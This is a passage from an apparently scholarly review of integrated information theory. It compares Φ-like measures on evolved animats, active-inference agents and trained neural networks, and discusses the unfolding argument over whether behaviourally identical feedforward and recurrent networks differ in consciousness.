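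Integrated networks may also turn up so often among the winners because more of the networks that can solve the task are integrated. Among animats that solved Task 1 perfectly, those with positive Φ had 341 different transition matrices and 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 60 and 44 for those with zero Φ. If a mutation is more likely to turn one good integrated network into another, lineages will tend to stay integrated even where integration doesn't improve the score. The team also count the variety among integrated networks as a benefit, since a varied population should cope better when the environment changes.

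### When something unexpected happens

Φ depends on an animat's current state, so it can change from one time step to the next while a single block falls. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) studied these changes in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, repeating the 2014 experiment with its easiest and hardest tasks. They evolved 50 lines on the easy task and 100 on the hard one, and calculated Φ with PyPhi, again using IIT 3.0.

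The replication was only partly successful. Φ was still higher in the hard task, but by much less than in 2014. The median was 0.18 in the hard task and 0.09 in the easy one, while the upper quartile was lower in the hard task, at 0.56 against 0.69. Most of the difference arose because average Φ was zero in 22 per cent of trials in the easy task and 8.3 per cent in the hard one. So the hard task seems to favour having *some* integration more than having a lot of it. The animats also learned faster than in 2014, and 34 of the 50 lines solved the easy task perfectly. The team suspect that improvements in the evolution software account for the differences from 2014, which would mean that the size of the original effect depended partly on how good the search was.

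The team measured unexpectedness as surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one tenth has 2.3. The animats are fixed logic circuits with no literal expectations, so the team took the probabilities from animats with perfect scores, counting how often their sensors were in each of the four possible states at each step of each kind of trial. An animat has high surprisal when its sensors are in a state that successful animats rarely encounter at that point.

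Surprisal jumped when the block first came into view, and Φ often changed at the same moment. A regression of the absolute change in Φ on the absolute change in surprisal gave a coefficient of 0.123, with a standard error of 0.013. An increase of 1 in surprisal, which means the input became about 2.7 times less likely, therefore goes with an extra change of about 0.12 in Φ. That is not negligible next to a median of 0.18.

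In the hard task, Φ and surprisal were positively correlated in 5,611 trials, negatively correlated in 4,489 and close to uncorrelated in 1,532. In trials with a positive correlation, Φ started low and rose when the block appeared, while in those with a negative correlation it started high and fell. The two patterns cancelled out when averaged over all the hard-task animats, so Φ hardly changed when the block came into view. Olesen and colleagues point out that both patterns could be regression to the mean, because a value near its minimum or maximum can move far in only one direction.

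It is also doubtful that surprise causes the changes in Φ. IIT 3.0 holds the sensors fixed in their current state while analysing the internal units, which respond to the sensors. Any change of input can therefore change Φ, whether or not it was expected. Surprisal also jumps mostly when the input changes, so the two would fluctuate together even if expectation played no role. Separating them would require comparing expected and unexpected versions of the same change in input, which this analysis does not do.

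### Four measures on the same agents

Langer and colleagues instead began with agents that have expectations. Their agents learn by *active inference*, in which an agent keeps an internal model of how the world changes and what it will observe, and adjusts the model to predict its observations better. The agent uses this model to choose actions likely to lead to preferred or informative observations.

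The 2026 revision of their paper describes the simulations in full. A round agent drives around a racetrack and detects walls with two ON/OFF sensors. It can move forward fast or slowly, or turn left or right, and if it touches a wall it is stuck until it turns away. The internal state of the agent's model consists of two, three or four binary nodes. The team trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps, took measurements every 1,000 steps, and analysed the second half of the training. When the agents had to learn the whole model at once, they ended up turning in one direction forever. The team therefore supplied the part of the model that links internal states to observations by sampling it, and the agents learned the rest.

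They related integration to free energy, which in this experiment is the surprisal of the next observation under the agent's own predictions, averaged over 100 steps. Lower free energy means better predictions.

Of the four integration measures, they had defined one themselves in earlier work. Φ_T compares the system with the closest system in which no node influences any other, and it comes to

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\big(X^{i}_{t+1};\,X^{\text{others}}_{t}\,\big|\,X^{i}_{t},W_t\big)$$

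Each term is the information that the other nodes' present states give about node *i*'s next state, once node *i*'s own present state and the outside influences *W* (here the agent's actions) are known. For the copying pair A and B from the worked example, the terms are 0.28 bits for A and 0.53 bits for B, which add up to 0.81 bits, the same as the pair's Φ under IIT 2.0. Deleting the connection from B to A removes only A's term and leaves a Φ_T of 0.53 bits, whereas φ_s drops to zero. Φ_T adds up all the influence between nodes, even if none of it returns to the node it came from.

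The other three measures were Φ from IIT 3.0 and both Φ and φ_s from IIT 4.0. For comparison, the team added multi-information, calculated over all the variables in the agent's model, including observations and actions. The table's middle column describes the rank correlations with free energy for four-node agents, which the team show only in plots. The last column gives the approximate ranges they report for a separate check against the surprisal of the current observation.

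| Measure | Correlation with free energy | Correlation with current surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-information | strongly negative | – |
| Φ_T | strongly negative | – |
| Φ (IIT 3.0) | negative, somewhat weaker | 0 to −0.3 |
| Φ (IIT 4.0) | weak | 0 to −0.2 |
| φ_s (IIT 4.0) | weak | about 0 |

The team made the separate check because the IIT 3.0 and 4.0 quantities describe a single state while free energy is an average, and this mismatch might have hidden a relationship. The check evidently didn't reveal one. The correlations with free energy got stronger from two nodes to four, so larger models might show stronger ones still, but the IIT calculations required too much computation for the team to test much larger models.

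Langer and colleagues conclude that the integration of information seems to go with lower free energy, but that the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it does not necessarily do so. The second claim is well supported for agents of this size. The first needs some care, because an appendix shows that free energy correlates more strongly with plain entropies of the model than with Φ_T or multi-information. These entropies measure how spread out the model's probabilities are and have nothing to do with integration. A model with sharp probabilities can predict well, and it also leaves more room for one node's state to be informative about another's. That alone might produce much of the correlation between integration and lower free energy.

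Free energy was also a poor predictor of the agents' success at keeping off the walls, with correlations of 0.01, −0.08 and −0.11 for two, three and four nodes. A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate close to zero, presumably because an agent stuck against a wall can easily predict what it will observe next. Without the agents that succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, the correlations were −0.23, −0.31 and −0.20, still too weak for free energy to serve as a measure of fitness. These agents therefore provide little evidence on whether integration helps with a task, which was the question in the animat experiments.

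The two IIT 4.0 quantities and the IIT 3.0 Φ were correlated with one another, and more weakly with Φ_T and multi-information. The team find even a weak correlation surprising, given how different the formulas are, and take it as a sign of consistency in the theory. That reading seems generous, because Φ_T, φ_s and the Φ of IIT 3.0 are all zero when the nodes do not influence each other, so some agreement is guaranteed. The differences between the measures matter more for the question of whether learning raises integration. For the same agents at the same moments, one formula gave a clear increase and another hardly any.

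The nodes are variables in the agent's model of the world, and the program never puts them into a definite state. It stores a probability for each combination of their values and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The Φ computed from the model belongs to an imaginary system that would behave according to the model, which is one step further from the hardware than the Φ of an animat's logic gates.

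### Why the networks stay so small

Sheneman and colleagues studied 16-unit animats that could learn during their lives. They estimated that finding the main complex of one animat at one moment would take about 24 hours. They needed hundreds of Φ values for hundreds of lineages, so they used atomic Φ instead.

The largest of these IIT 4.0 examples are two 13-unit networks that Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) designed by hand in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* to detect short patterns in a row of eight inputs. With all its units OFF, one of them has 115 distinctions, 54,432 relations and a Φ of 404.44. To reduce computation, they treated the network as part of a larger complex and did not check for every state that it was the most irreducible candidate. The highest Φ of any 2014 animat in any state was 4.125, but little can be inferred about the networks from the hundredfold difference,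 because only the IIT 4.0 figure includes relations.

Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for small networks. If integration is useful because units are scarce, these are also the networks most likely to need it, so it would be risky to extrapolate the animat results on Φ and memory to a trained network with thousands of units.

A direct test would be to train a small recurrent network by gradient descent and analyse it with PyPhi, but nobody appears to have published one. A network of eight recurrent units would be small enough, but Mayner and colleagues wrote PyPhi for units with two states, and gradient descent normally produces units with continuous values. A researcher could count a unit as ON when its value is above 0.5, but values of 0.6 and 0.9 would then both count as ON while having different effects on the next step. To fill in the table of transition probabilities, the researcher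 would have to decide how often each value occurs, probably from a recording, and would lose much of the advantage of intervening on the network.

The closest work uses other quantities. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) tracks a specially defined "feedforward integrated information" in networks during gradient-based training. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference* (2026) reports that trained agents score lower than untrained ones on a measure that splits information into separate components. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated φ exactly for networks of four and five binary units, but for trained recurrent networks and language models they replaced it with the size of the circuit that carries out a computation.

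## Simpler measures for larger networks, computed from activity or weights

A single hidden layer of a modest trained network can have hundreds of units, far more than the 10 to 12 that PyPhi can handle in a practical amount of time. A unit that can take any real value also has infinitely many states, too many to list in a transition probability matrix. If the value has no upper or lower limit, there is no unique way to weight all the states equally, as IIT requires. Neuroscientists met these obstacles first, when they looked for a version of Φ they could compute from brain recordings, and researchers now apply several of the resulting formulas to trained networks.

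### Measures for recorded activity

Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, began with the IIT 2.0 formula and replaced its equal weights with the frequencies of the states in a recording. Write $X_t$ for the state of the whole system at time $t$, and $M^1_t$ and $M^2_t$ for the states of its two parts. Their "empirical" Φ is

$$\Phi_E = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t)-\sum_{k=1}^{2} I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t)$$

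*I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and τ is the delay between the two moments. The first term measures the information that the whole system's present state provides about its earlier state. The sum adds up the information that each part's present state provides about its own earlier state. For every possible split into two parts, the calculation divides the difference between these terms by the smaller of the two parts' entropies, then selects the split with the lowest result. For continuous units, entropy depends on the scale of measurement and can be negative, so the choice of split can be unstable.

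If the activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, each term needs only covariances:

$$I(X_{t-\tau};X_t)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma(X_t)}{\det\Sigma(X_t\mid X_{t-\tau})}$$

The numerator measures how widely the states spread, and the denominator measures how much spread remains once the earlier state is known. A network of 100 units then requires a 200-by-200 table of covariances instead of a transition matrix with 2¹⁰⁰ rows or more. The recording must also be stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. Training changes them, so researchers have to freeze the weights before recording.

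Φ_AR, from the same paper, uses the errors of a linear regression that predicts one state from the other. Writing $E$ for those errors, it is

$$\Phi_{AR}=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma(X)}{\det\Sigma(E^{X})}-\sum_{k=1}^{2}\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma(M^k)}{\det\Sigma(E^{M^k})}$$

Φ_AR equals Φ_E for Gaussian data. For other data it remains easy to compute, but *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016) points out that it can no longer be interpreted in terms of Shannon information. It then measures how much better a linear prediction from the whole system is than one from its parts. Data from trained networks are probably usually non-Gaussian, because their units apply nonlinear functions.

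According to Barrett and Seth, weighting all states equally measures a system's capacity (what it could do), while using the states' recorded frequencies measures a process (what it actually does). Two networks with the same connection weights can therefore have different values of Φ_E if one receives more monotonous input.

Φ_E also has no one-way cuts. For the copying pair A and B, it has the same values as the Φ_T of Langer and colleagues. Both measures are 0.81 bits with both connections and 0.53 bits with only the connection from A to B, where φ_s is zero.

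Finally, Φ_E can be negative. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) gives the example of two bits that always agree and keep their value. Each bit carries 1 bit of information about its own past, and the pair also carries only 1 bit about its past, so Φ_E is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Two attempts to fix the bounds

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, argued that integrated information should never be negative and should never exceed the information in the whole system. Their measure, Φ*, imagines someone trying to work out the earlier state from the present one. The best decoder uses the true probabilities. A "mismatched" decoder uses

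$$q(X_t\mid X_{t-\tau})=\prod_i p(M^i_t\mid M^i_{t-\tau})$$

which treats the parts as if they never influenced one another. If the mismatched decoder can still extract $I^*$ bits, then $\Phi^*=I(X_{t-\tau};X_t)-I^*$. For the two bits that always agree, ignoring one of them costs the decoder nothing, so Φ* is 0 rather than −1. Finding $I^*$ takes a search over a single number, which is quick for discrete or Gaussian data and very hard for anything else.

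Φ_G comes from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, measured the distance from the recorded distribution *p* to the nearest distribution *q* in which each part's present depends only on its own past:

$$\Phi_G=\min_q D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad q(M^i_t\mid X_{t-\tau})=q(M^i_t\mid M^i_{t-\tau})$$

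$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the Gaussian case, the divergence compares the errors of two regressions, one with all the connections and one with the coefficients between parts set to zero. The distribution *q* may still contain correlations between the parts at the same moment, which lowers Φ_G for the copying pair to at most 0.64 bits, while Φ* and Φ_E are both 0.81 bits. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari call the interactions causal, but explain that they mean causation inferred statistically from observation, which need not be physical.

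| Measure | What it assumes | Cut in the original paper | Needs intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_E | Stationary data; easy to compute only if Gaussian | Weakest division into two parts, after normalising | No |
| Φ_AR | Stationary data; linear prediction | Weakest division into two parts, after normalising | No |
| Φ* | Stationary data; practical if discrete or Gaussian | Any division the analyst supplies | No |
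| Φ_G | Stationary data; practical if discrete or Gaussian, with a numerical search | Any division the analyst supplies | No |

### Two units with a common input

Because nobody intervenes on the network, a shared source of input can be mistaken for a connection. The formula that Edlund and colleagues used, which later papers call stochastic interaction, makes this mistake with the two sensors described in the discussion of the maze experiments. The newer measures handle that case correctly but fail in a slightly different one.

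Suppose a source C sends its state to units A and B, which copy it perfectly and have no connection to each other. The table gives the results in bits for three versions of this arrangement, with φ_s in the last column.

| Behaviour of the input | Stochastic interaction | Φ_E | Φ* | Φ_G | φ_s of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coin flip at each step, reaching A and B together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
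| New coin flip at each step, reaching B one step after A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps its value with probability 0.9, reaching A and B together | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the input reaches B late, B's present state always equals A's previous state, so the pair's present state carries 1 bit of information about its past. Neither unit's present state carries information about that unit's own past, because each coin flip is independent. Φ_E is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and Φ* and Φ_G have the same value. But if a programmer switches A ON by hand, B does not respond. A recording of this pair is identical to a recording of a pair in which B really does copy A, so no formula that uses only the recording could distinguish the two.

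The zeros for Φ_G and Φ* in the last row also depend on perfect copying. If A and B copied the persistent input with occasional errors, A's past would help predict B's present, and Φ_G would be positive.

All the units in a layer of a trained network receive signals from the same source, and in a recurrent network some units respond to an input sooner than others. *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020) represents a common outside influence with an extra hidden variable. This makes sense for a brain recording, but intervening is simpler in an artificial network.

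### Six measures on the same simulated networks

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six measures on simulated networks in which each unit's next value is a weighted sum of the present values plus Gaussian noise. The Gaussian assumption is exactly true for such networks, so it can't explain any disagreement between the measures. Two of the six not yet discussed are integrated synergy, which counts only the information about the future that the parts provide jointly, and causal density, which is the average influence of one unit on another, given the rest. All six measures were computed using the same cuts, which split each network into two halves of equal size, so that their results can be compared fairly.

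They first increased the correlation between the noise in two connected units, and then ranked six networks of eight units.

| Measure | Effect of more correlated noise (two units) | Highest-ranked network (eight units) |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_E | Falls and becomes negative | One-way ring |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Optimised, varied weights |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | One-way ring |
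| Φ_G | None | One-way ring |
| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero | One-way ring |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Optimised, varied weights |

Barrett and Seth had found the optimised network by searching for wiring with a high Φ_E. The fully connected network ranked last on all six measures, but most of the order in between varied from measure to measure. Which network ranks first also depends on the overall strength of the connections. Mediano and colleagues scaled every network to 90 per cent of the strength at which its activity would become unstable. At 50 per cent, the optimised networks have a higher Φ_E than the ring.

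Φ_G and integrated synergy ranked the six networks in the same order as the plain mutual information between past and present, so the cut did not affect their ranking.

Mediano and colleagues call Φ_E's behaviour erratic. They found that stochastic interaction mostly reflects correlated noise and that Φ_G mostly reflects connection strength. They recommend Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density, in part because these are highest when the units are neither independent nor fully synchronised. That is a reasonable test for a measure of complex dynamics, but it doesn't show which measure comes closest to IIT's own Φ, and they advise caution about treating any of them as an approximation to it. A value labelled "Φ" means little unless the researcher also names the formula, the cut and the time step.

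None of the six removes the need to search for the weakest cut, either. Eight units can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways, but 40 units can be divided in about 69 billion. The paper's claim that the work grows only with the square of the number of units seems to be a mistake. *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* belongs to a line of work that tests only a few promising cuts. This approach can handle networks of hundreds of units, provided the weakest cut is among those tested.

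### Noise injected layer by layer

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel did intervene, in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They overwrote the activations of one layer $L_1$ with random values, independently for each neuron and with all values equally likely, and measured how much information reached the next layer $L_2$:

$$EI = I(L_1;L_2)\mid do(L_1=H^{max})$$

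They call this effective information. The "do" marks an intervention, and $H^{max}$ stands for the most random input possible. Because they generate the noise themselves, no common source can produce a spurious correlation, and any information in $L_2$ must have come through the connections. They sort the activations into a fixed number of bins to keep the result finite.

Their feedforward integrated information subtracts what each pair of neurons carries separately while the noise is on:

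$$\varphi_{feedforward}=EI-\sum_{i\in L_1,\,j\in L_2} I(i;j)$$

For example, a network could have two inputs and one output that is ON exactly when the inputs differ. The output gives 1 bit of information about the two inputs together and none about either one alone, so φ_feedforward is 1 bit, because this measure requires only that inputs act jointly on a later layer. The same network has a φ_s of zero, as every feedforward network does, because a nonzero φ_s requires feedback.

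φ_feedforward can also be negative. If one input drives two outputs that both copy it, EI is 1 bit but the pairs add up to 2, which gives −1. Marrow and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that joint effects are mostly noisy. This layer has no noise, though. The sum just counts the same bit twice.

They trained small networks on two standard datasets, Iris and MNIST. For Iris, where the task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements, the layers had 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the layers had 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To make the calculation feasible, they shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9. They trained each kind of network three times.

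Effective information changed most while the networks' error was falling fastest and was almost flat once they began to overfit. In many hidden and output layers, it first rose as individual connections transmitted more, then fell as their effects overlapped more. φ_feedforward ended up higher in the digit networks than in the flower networks, though the results appear only as curves, with no summary figures. Marrow and colleagues attribute the difference to the digit task being harder, but the digit networks were also larger. Since the study did not compare networks of equal size, size could be the explanation.

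Sampling is a further problem. They used 10 million random inputs per calculation, which was enough in their tests for layers up to six neurons wide. The first layer of the digit networks has 25 neurons, which gives about 34 million joint states even with only two bins per neuron. Most of those states would come up once or not at all, so the estimate for that layer is doubtful. Intervention solves the common-input problem but again severely limits the size of the networks that can be measured.

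### Values from larger trained networks

Later studies of larger networks have mostly returned to computing measures from recorded activity. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the measure Φ_r aligns with reward in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Φ_r adds up selected components of the information that passes from one moment to the next, including what can be predicted only from the whole system.

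Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, adapted the same method to an agent that learns to predict its surroundings without reward. The agent moves around a 15 × 9 grid. It has a 16-unit feedforward component that encodes what is nearby and a 12-unit recurrent component that builds up a history. Pae trained 30 copies and recorded them with the weights frozen. The method measures how well each unit predicts each other unit one step later, assuming Gaussian relationships, and splits the units into two weakly linked groups. It then averages each group into a single number at each step and calculates Φ_r from the two resulting series.

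The recurrent component had an average Φ_r of 1.42, compared with 0.011 for the feedforward one. Shuffling the time steps reduced the recurrent value to 0.009, so it depends on the order of events. But untrained agents with random weights averaged 2.98, about twice the trained value. Pae concludes that the recurrent architecture accounts for most of Φ_r and warns against using the total as a measure of learned integration. The averaging is also a reason for caution, because it reduces twelve units to two numbers and loses anything that cancels out within a group.

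In *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, Miyanishi and Mitani (2024) applied the Φ_E formula to GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. A transformer has no internal loops, so they defined its state by the tokens it generates, each of which becomes part of the next input. They then trained the model on Wikipedia text to improve both Φ_E and perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Φ_E was negative and strongly correlated with perplexity.

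Miyanishi and Mitani take the negative value to mean that GPT-2 has too little cause-effect power to behave like a conscious agent. But the value may be negative simply because the two parts carry overlapping information that the formula counts twice, as in the common-input example. Their mathematical argument for a link with perplexity also assumes that Φ_E is far above zero, but the value they found is negative.

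### Strong and weak readings of IIT

In 2022 Mediano, Barrett, Seth and two colleagues distinguished a strong from a weak reading of IIT. According to the strong reading, consciousness *is* integrated information as the theory defines it, so one correct formula applies to every physical system. The weak reading is only that measures of information and integration correlate with differences in conscious state and may help explain them. Several formulas can then be useful, and experiments decide between them.

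The strong reading gives little support to the measures in this section. φ_feedforward assigns positive values to systems that are not integrated at all under IIT, and the others measure observed behaviour instead of capacity. Barrett and Seth noticed the conflict between behaviour and capacity in 2011 and suggested that the theory might have to change to treat consciousness as a process rather than a capacity.

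*Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* criticizes the weak reading too. It argues that it is arbitrary to keep information and integration while dropping the theory's other requirements, especially the requirement that the information exist for the system itself. Without that requirement, someone has to explain who reads the information and what it means. A defender can answer that a correlate only has to be reliable. *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* proposes a fast Φ-like statistic for large systems, which it places close to weak IIT and does not present as equal to Φ.

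Researchers can test these measures on brains by comparing waking with deep sleep or anaesthesia, and by asking people whether they were conscious. Nobody has an independent way to find out whether a trained network is conscious, so even a measure that worked perfectly in brains would need a further argument before its value for a network could count as evidence of consciousness.

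## Networks that behave alike but differ in Φ

One might try to find out whether a trained network is conscious by watching what it does. Under IIT this cannot work, because two networks can behave identically and have completely different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three small circuits that could each run a tollbooth, counting eight valid coins before the gate opens. The first two are three-unit complexes with the same φ_s, 2 ibits, but the second has fewer distinctions and relations, and its Φ is much lower, at 3.64 ibits. The third is feedforward, so its φ_s is zero. (All three are deterministic, so under the 2025 revision of the formula every one of them would score zero, but noisy networks can differ in the same way.)

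IIT's supporters have long accepted this consequence. *Consciousness* (2014), an essay defending the theory, describes a feedforward network that reproduces the behaviour of a human brain for a limited time. The network would pass for a human in conversation but have a Φ of zero. The essay calls it a "perfect" zombie, which acts as if it were conscious but has no experience.

### The unfolding argument

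*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses the same fact to argue against the theory. To unfold a recurrent network of *n* units that runs for *T* steps, one builds *T* + 1 layers of *n* units each. The first layer holds the starting state, and each later layer computes the network's next state from the layer before it. The last layer reaches the same final state as the original network, but signals only move forward, so φ_s is zero. This construction also works for noisy networks, as He and colleagues prove. Doerig and colleagues rely instead on older theorems showing that both feedforward and recurrent networks can approximate any input–output function.

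Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input–output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it looks inside them.
4. Looking inside does not show which of them is conscious, because the internal basis of consciousness is what the research is trying to discover.

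IIT is false if its supporters allow that the feedforward copy may be conscious, and no experiment could ever support them if they insist that it is not.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who removes the part of a patient's brain that processes sound and puts a feedforward implant in its place. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the original tissue. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music, but according to IIT the patient's experience has changed.

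Φ can also be made as high as one likes without changing a network's output. One can insert a highly integrated device into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo the device's effect on the signal. With a suitable device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

An unfolded copy usually needs many more units than the original, but not always. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) takes an integrated system with eight states and constructs a system with a Φ of zero that goes through the same sequence of states under different labels. Eight states require only three binary units, so the copy needs no more units than the original. However, the construction uses units that copy their own previous state. IIT 4.0 allows such a unit to be a complex by itself, so this "zombie" is sure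 to count as unconscious only under the earlier version of the theory.

### Replies and counter-replies

Many of the replies object that the argument leaves out first-person experience. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, were among the first to say so. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that people know from their own case that they are conscious, and trust other people's reports partly because other people's brains resemble their own. A feedforward robot lacks that resemblance, so they think its reports deserve less trust. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, likewise argues that first-person experience validates the reports of healthy adults but would not validate those of a substitute system.

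Usher and colleagues also deny that internal measurements make a test circular. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent processing in part of their own brains and notice whether their experience changed, without assuming beforehand that recurrence matters.

Defenders of the unfolding argument, whose remarks Usher and colleagues discuss, reply that private experience becomes scientific evidence only when someone reports it publicly. The patient with the implant would give the same reports as before. So the magnetic-pulse experiment could show that human experience depends on recurrent processing, but not whether it depends on the loops themselves or on their function, which a feedforward circuit could also perform.

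Usher and colleagues' second objection is that the argument proves too much, because different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour. In principle, a robot could find all its responses in an enormous lookup table, without any reasoning or memory search. If behaviour were the only admissible evidence, nobody could test theories that identify consciousness with a kind of information processing, or test much of cognitive science. Defenders of the argument reply that a lookup table with the right behaviour does carry out the relevant function, if the function is defined broadly enough. Usher and colleagues consider this behaviourism, because looking up an answer and working it out are different algorithms.

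Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turned the problem into a general dilemma. Researchers infer an experience from reports or other behaviour, while a theory predicts one from internal data such as brain activity. If the internal data can always be changed without changing the report, then there are two systems with the same report, and therefore the same inferred experience, for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences. At least one prediction must disagree with the inference. Since this holds for every possible report, either all the inferences are wrong or the theory is already false. But if a theory's predictions depend entirely on the reports, prediction and inference can never disagree in an informative way, and no experiment can test the theory.

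Artificial networks are one of Kleiner and Hoel's main examples. The output layer provides the report, and a programmer can change the hidden units while keeping the output the same. They therefore blame the field's reliance on reports, not IIT in particular.

*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) offers a proof that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories do not escape the dilemma, because a system can be replaced with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, the theory faces the first half of the dilemma, and if the prediction never changes, the theory is trivial.

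Usher and colleagues recommend that, for now, researchers avoid the dilemma by testing theories only on humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that this means treating the behaviour of animals and machines as no evidence at all, and that substitutions may be possible even within human brains. The restriction seems a reasonable start because human brains are so alike, but it rules out testing the theory directly on artificial networks. A Φ computed for a trained network would then depend on extending a theory from humans to a very different kind of system, and the network's own behaviour could neither confirm nor refute the result.

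### Two noisy networks with the same output

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which every step can be calculated. In the recurrent network, each of four units takes input from the other three and switches ON if an odd number of them are ON. The units do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, so all four are correct together with probability 0.44. The cut that makes the least difference removes the three inputs of the least reliable unit, leaving it equally likely to be ON or OFF. This gives a φ_s of 0.44 × log₂(0.78 / 0.5), or 0.28 bits (the ibits of IIT 4.0). The cap introduced in 2025 is 1.18 here, so it does not lower the value.

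The other network is a feedforward chain. Unit 1 is on or off at random with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with reliability 0.697. Unit 1 has no inputs, so a partition that cuts only inputs to unit 1 changes nothing, and φ_s is zero.

In a behavioural trial, an experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. In the recurrent network's first step, units 2, 3 and 4 each compute the parity (odd or even) of unit 1 and two other units. In the second, unit 1 computes the parity of those three results. This counts unit 1's starting state three times and every other starting state twice. Pairs cancel, so the output matches the input unless an odd number of the four noisy calculations go wrong. The probability of a match is 0.578. In the chain, the output matches if both copying steps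 succeed or both fail, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², also 0.578.

This holds for all 16 starting states, so any series of results is equally likely from either network, and running more trials would not help distinguish them.

Recording unit 2 after the first step changes this. In the recurrent network, unit 2 holds the parity of units 1, 3 and 4, but in the chain it copies unit 1. The table gives the probabilities for a sensor that misreads 10 per cent of the time, the error rate that He and colleagues assume.

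| What the experimenter compares with the input | Starting states | Chance of a match, recurrent network | Chance of a match, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after two steps | All | 56% | 56% |
| Unit 2 after one step | Units 3 and 4 equal | 74% | 66% |
| Unit 2 after one step | Units 3 and 4 different | 26% | 66% |

If the network is the recurrent one, a typical trial multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.19, and the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. If the experimenter records all four units, reaching the same odds takes only about four trials. These odds compare two networks that the experimenter has already described in full. Establishing that an unknown network is integrated would be harder.

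The outputs match only at a delay of two steps. The probabilities can differ by 48 percentage points after one step and by 7 after three, so an experimenter free to choose the delay could distinguish the networks by behaviour alone. The larger, layered copy removes this difference, because reading each layer in turn reproduces the original network's outputs at every step up to the last.

He and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot decide between two implementations but other experiments can. This is correct, though it does not refute Doerig and colleagues, whose third premise already makes an exception for internal measurements. Recording the activity of unit 2 shows which network has loops, but it does not show that loops produce experience.

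### Which trained networks have loops

φ_s is zero unless every unit can affect every other, so a diagram of the connections is often enough to show that it is zero.

| Network | How signals can return | φ_s of its artificial neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron or convolutional network | They cannot | Zero |
| Recurrent network, including gated types such as LSTMs | From hidden units to hidden units at the next time step | Can be positive for the hidden units |
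| Echo state network (a fixed recurrent pool with a trained output layer) | Within the pool | Can be positive for the pool |
| Transformer, one pass | They cannot | Zero |
| Transformer generating text | Through each token it produces | Depends on the units and time step |

A recurrent network can have zero φ, as some of the 2014 animats did, although Doerig and colleagues write that recurrent systems always have a positive φ. Under the 2025 revision, ordinary recurrent networks would also score zero.

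In a transformer, attention lets the activations at one position in the text draw on those at other positions. During a forward pass, each layer takes input only from the layer below, so attention creates no feedback. If the units are the artificial neurons at each layer and position, the pass is therefore feedforward and φ_s is zero.

When a transformer generates text, the token it produces becomes part of its next input, so something computed in the top layer does reach the bottom layer. Whether this counts as a loop depends on how one describes the system:

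- If every neuron at every text position is a separate unit, there is still no loop. The new token creates activations at a new position, and the old ones never change. φ_s is zero however long the text becomes.
- If a neuron counts as the same unit each time the model processes a new token, there is a loop. It runs up through the layers, out through the token and back to the bottom. φ_s could then be positive, but all the feedback from top to bottom passes through a single token, which is the kind of weak point that the search for the least damaging cut tends to find.
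- If the units are the places in a fixed-length window of recent tokens, there is a loop as well. The newest token depends on all the others, and then moves back one place at each step.

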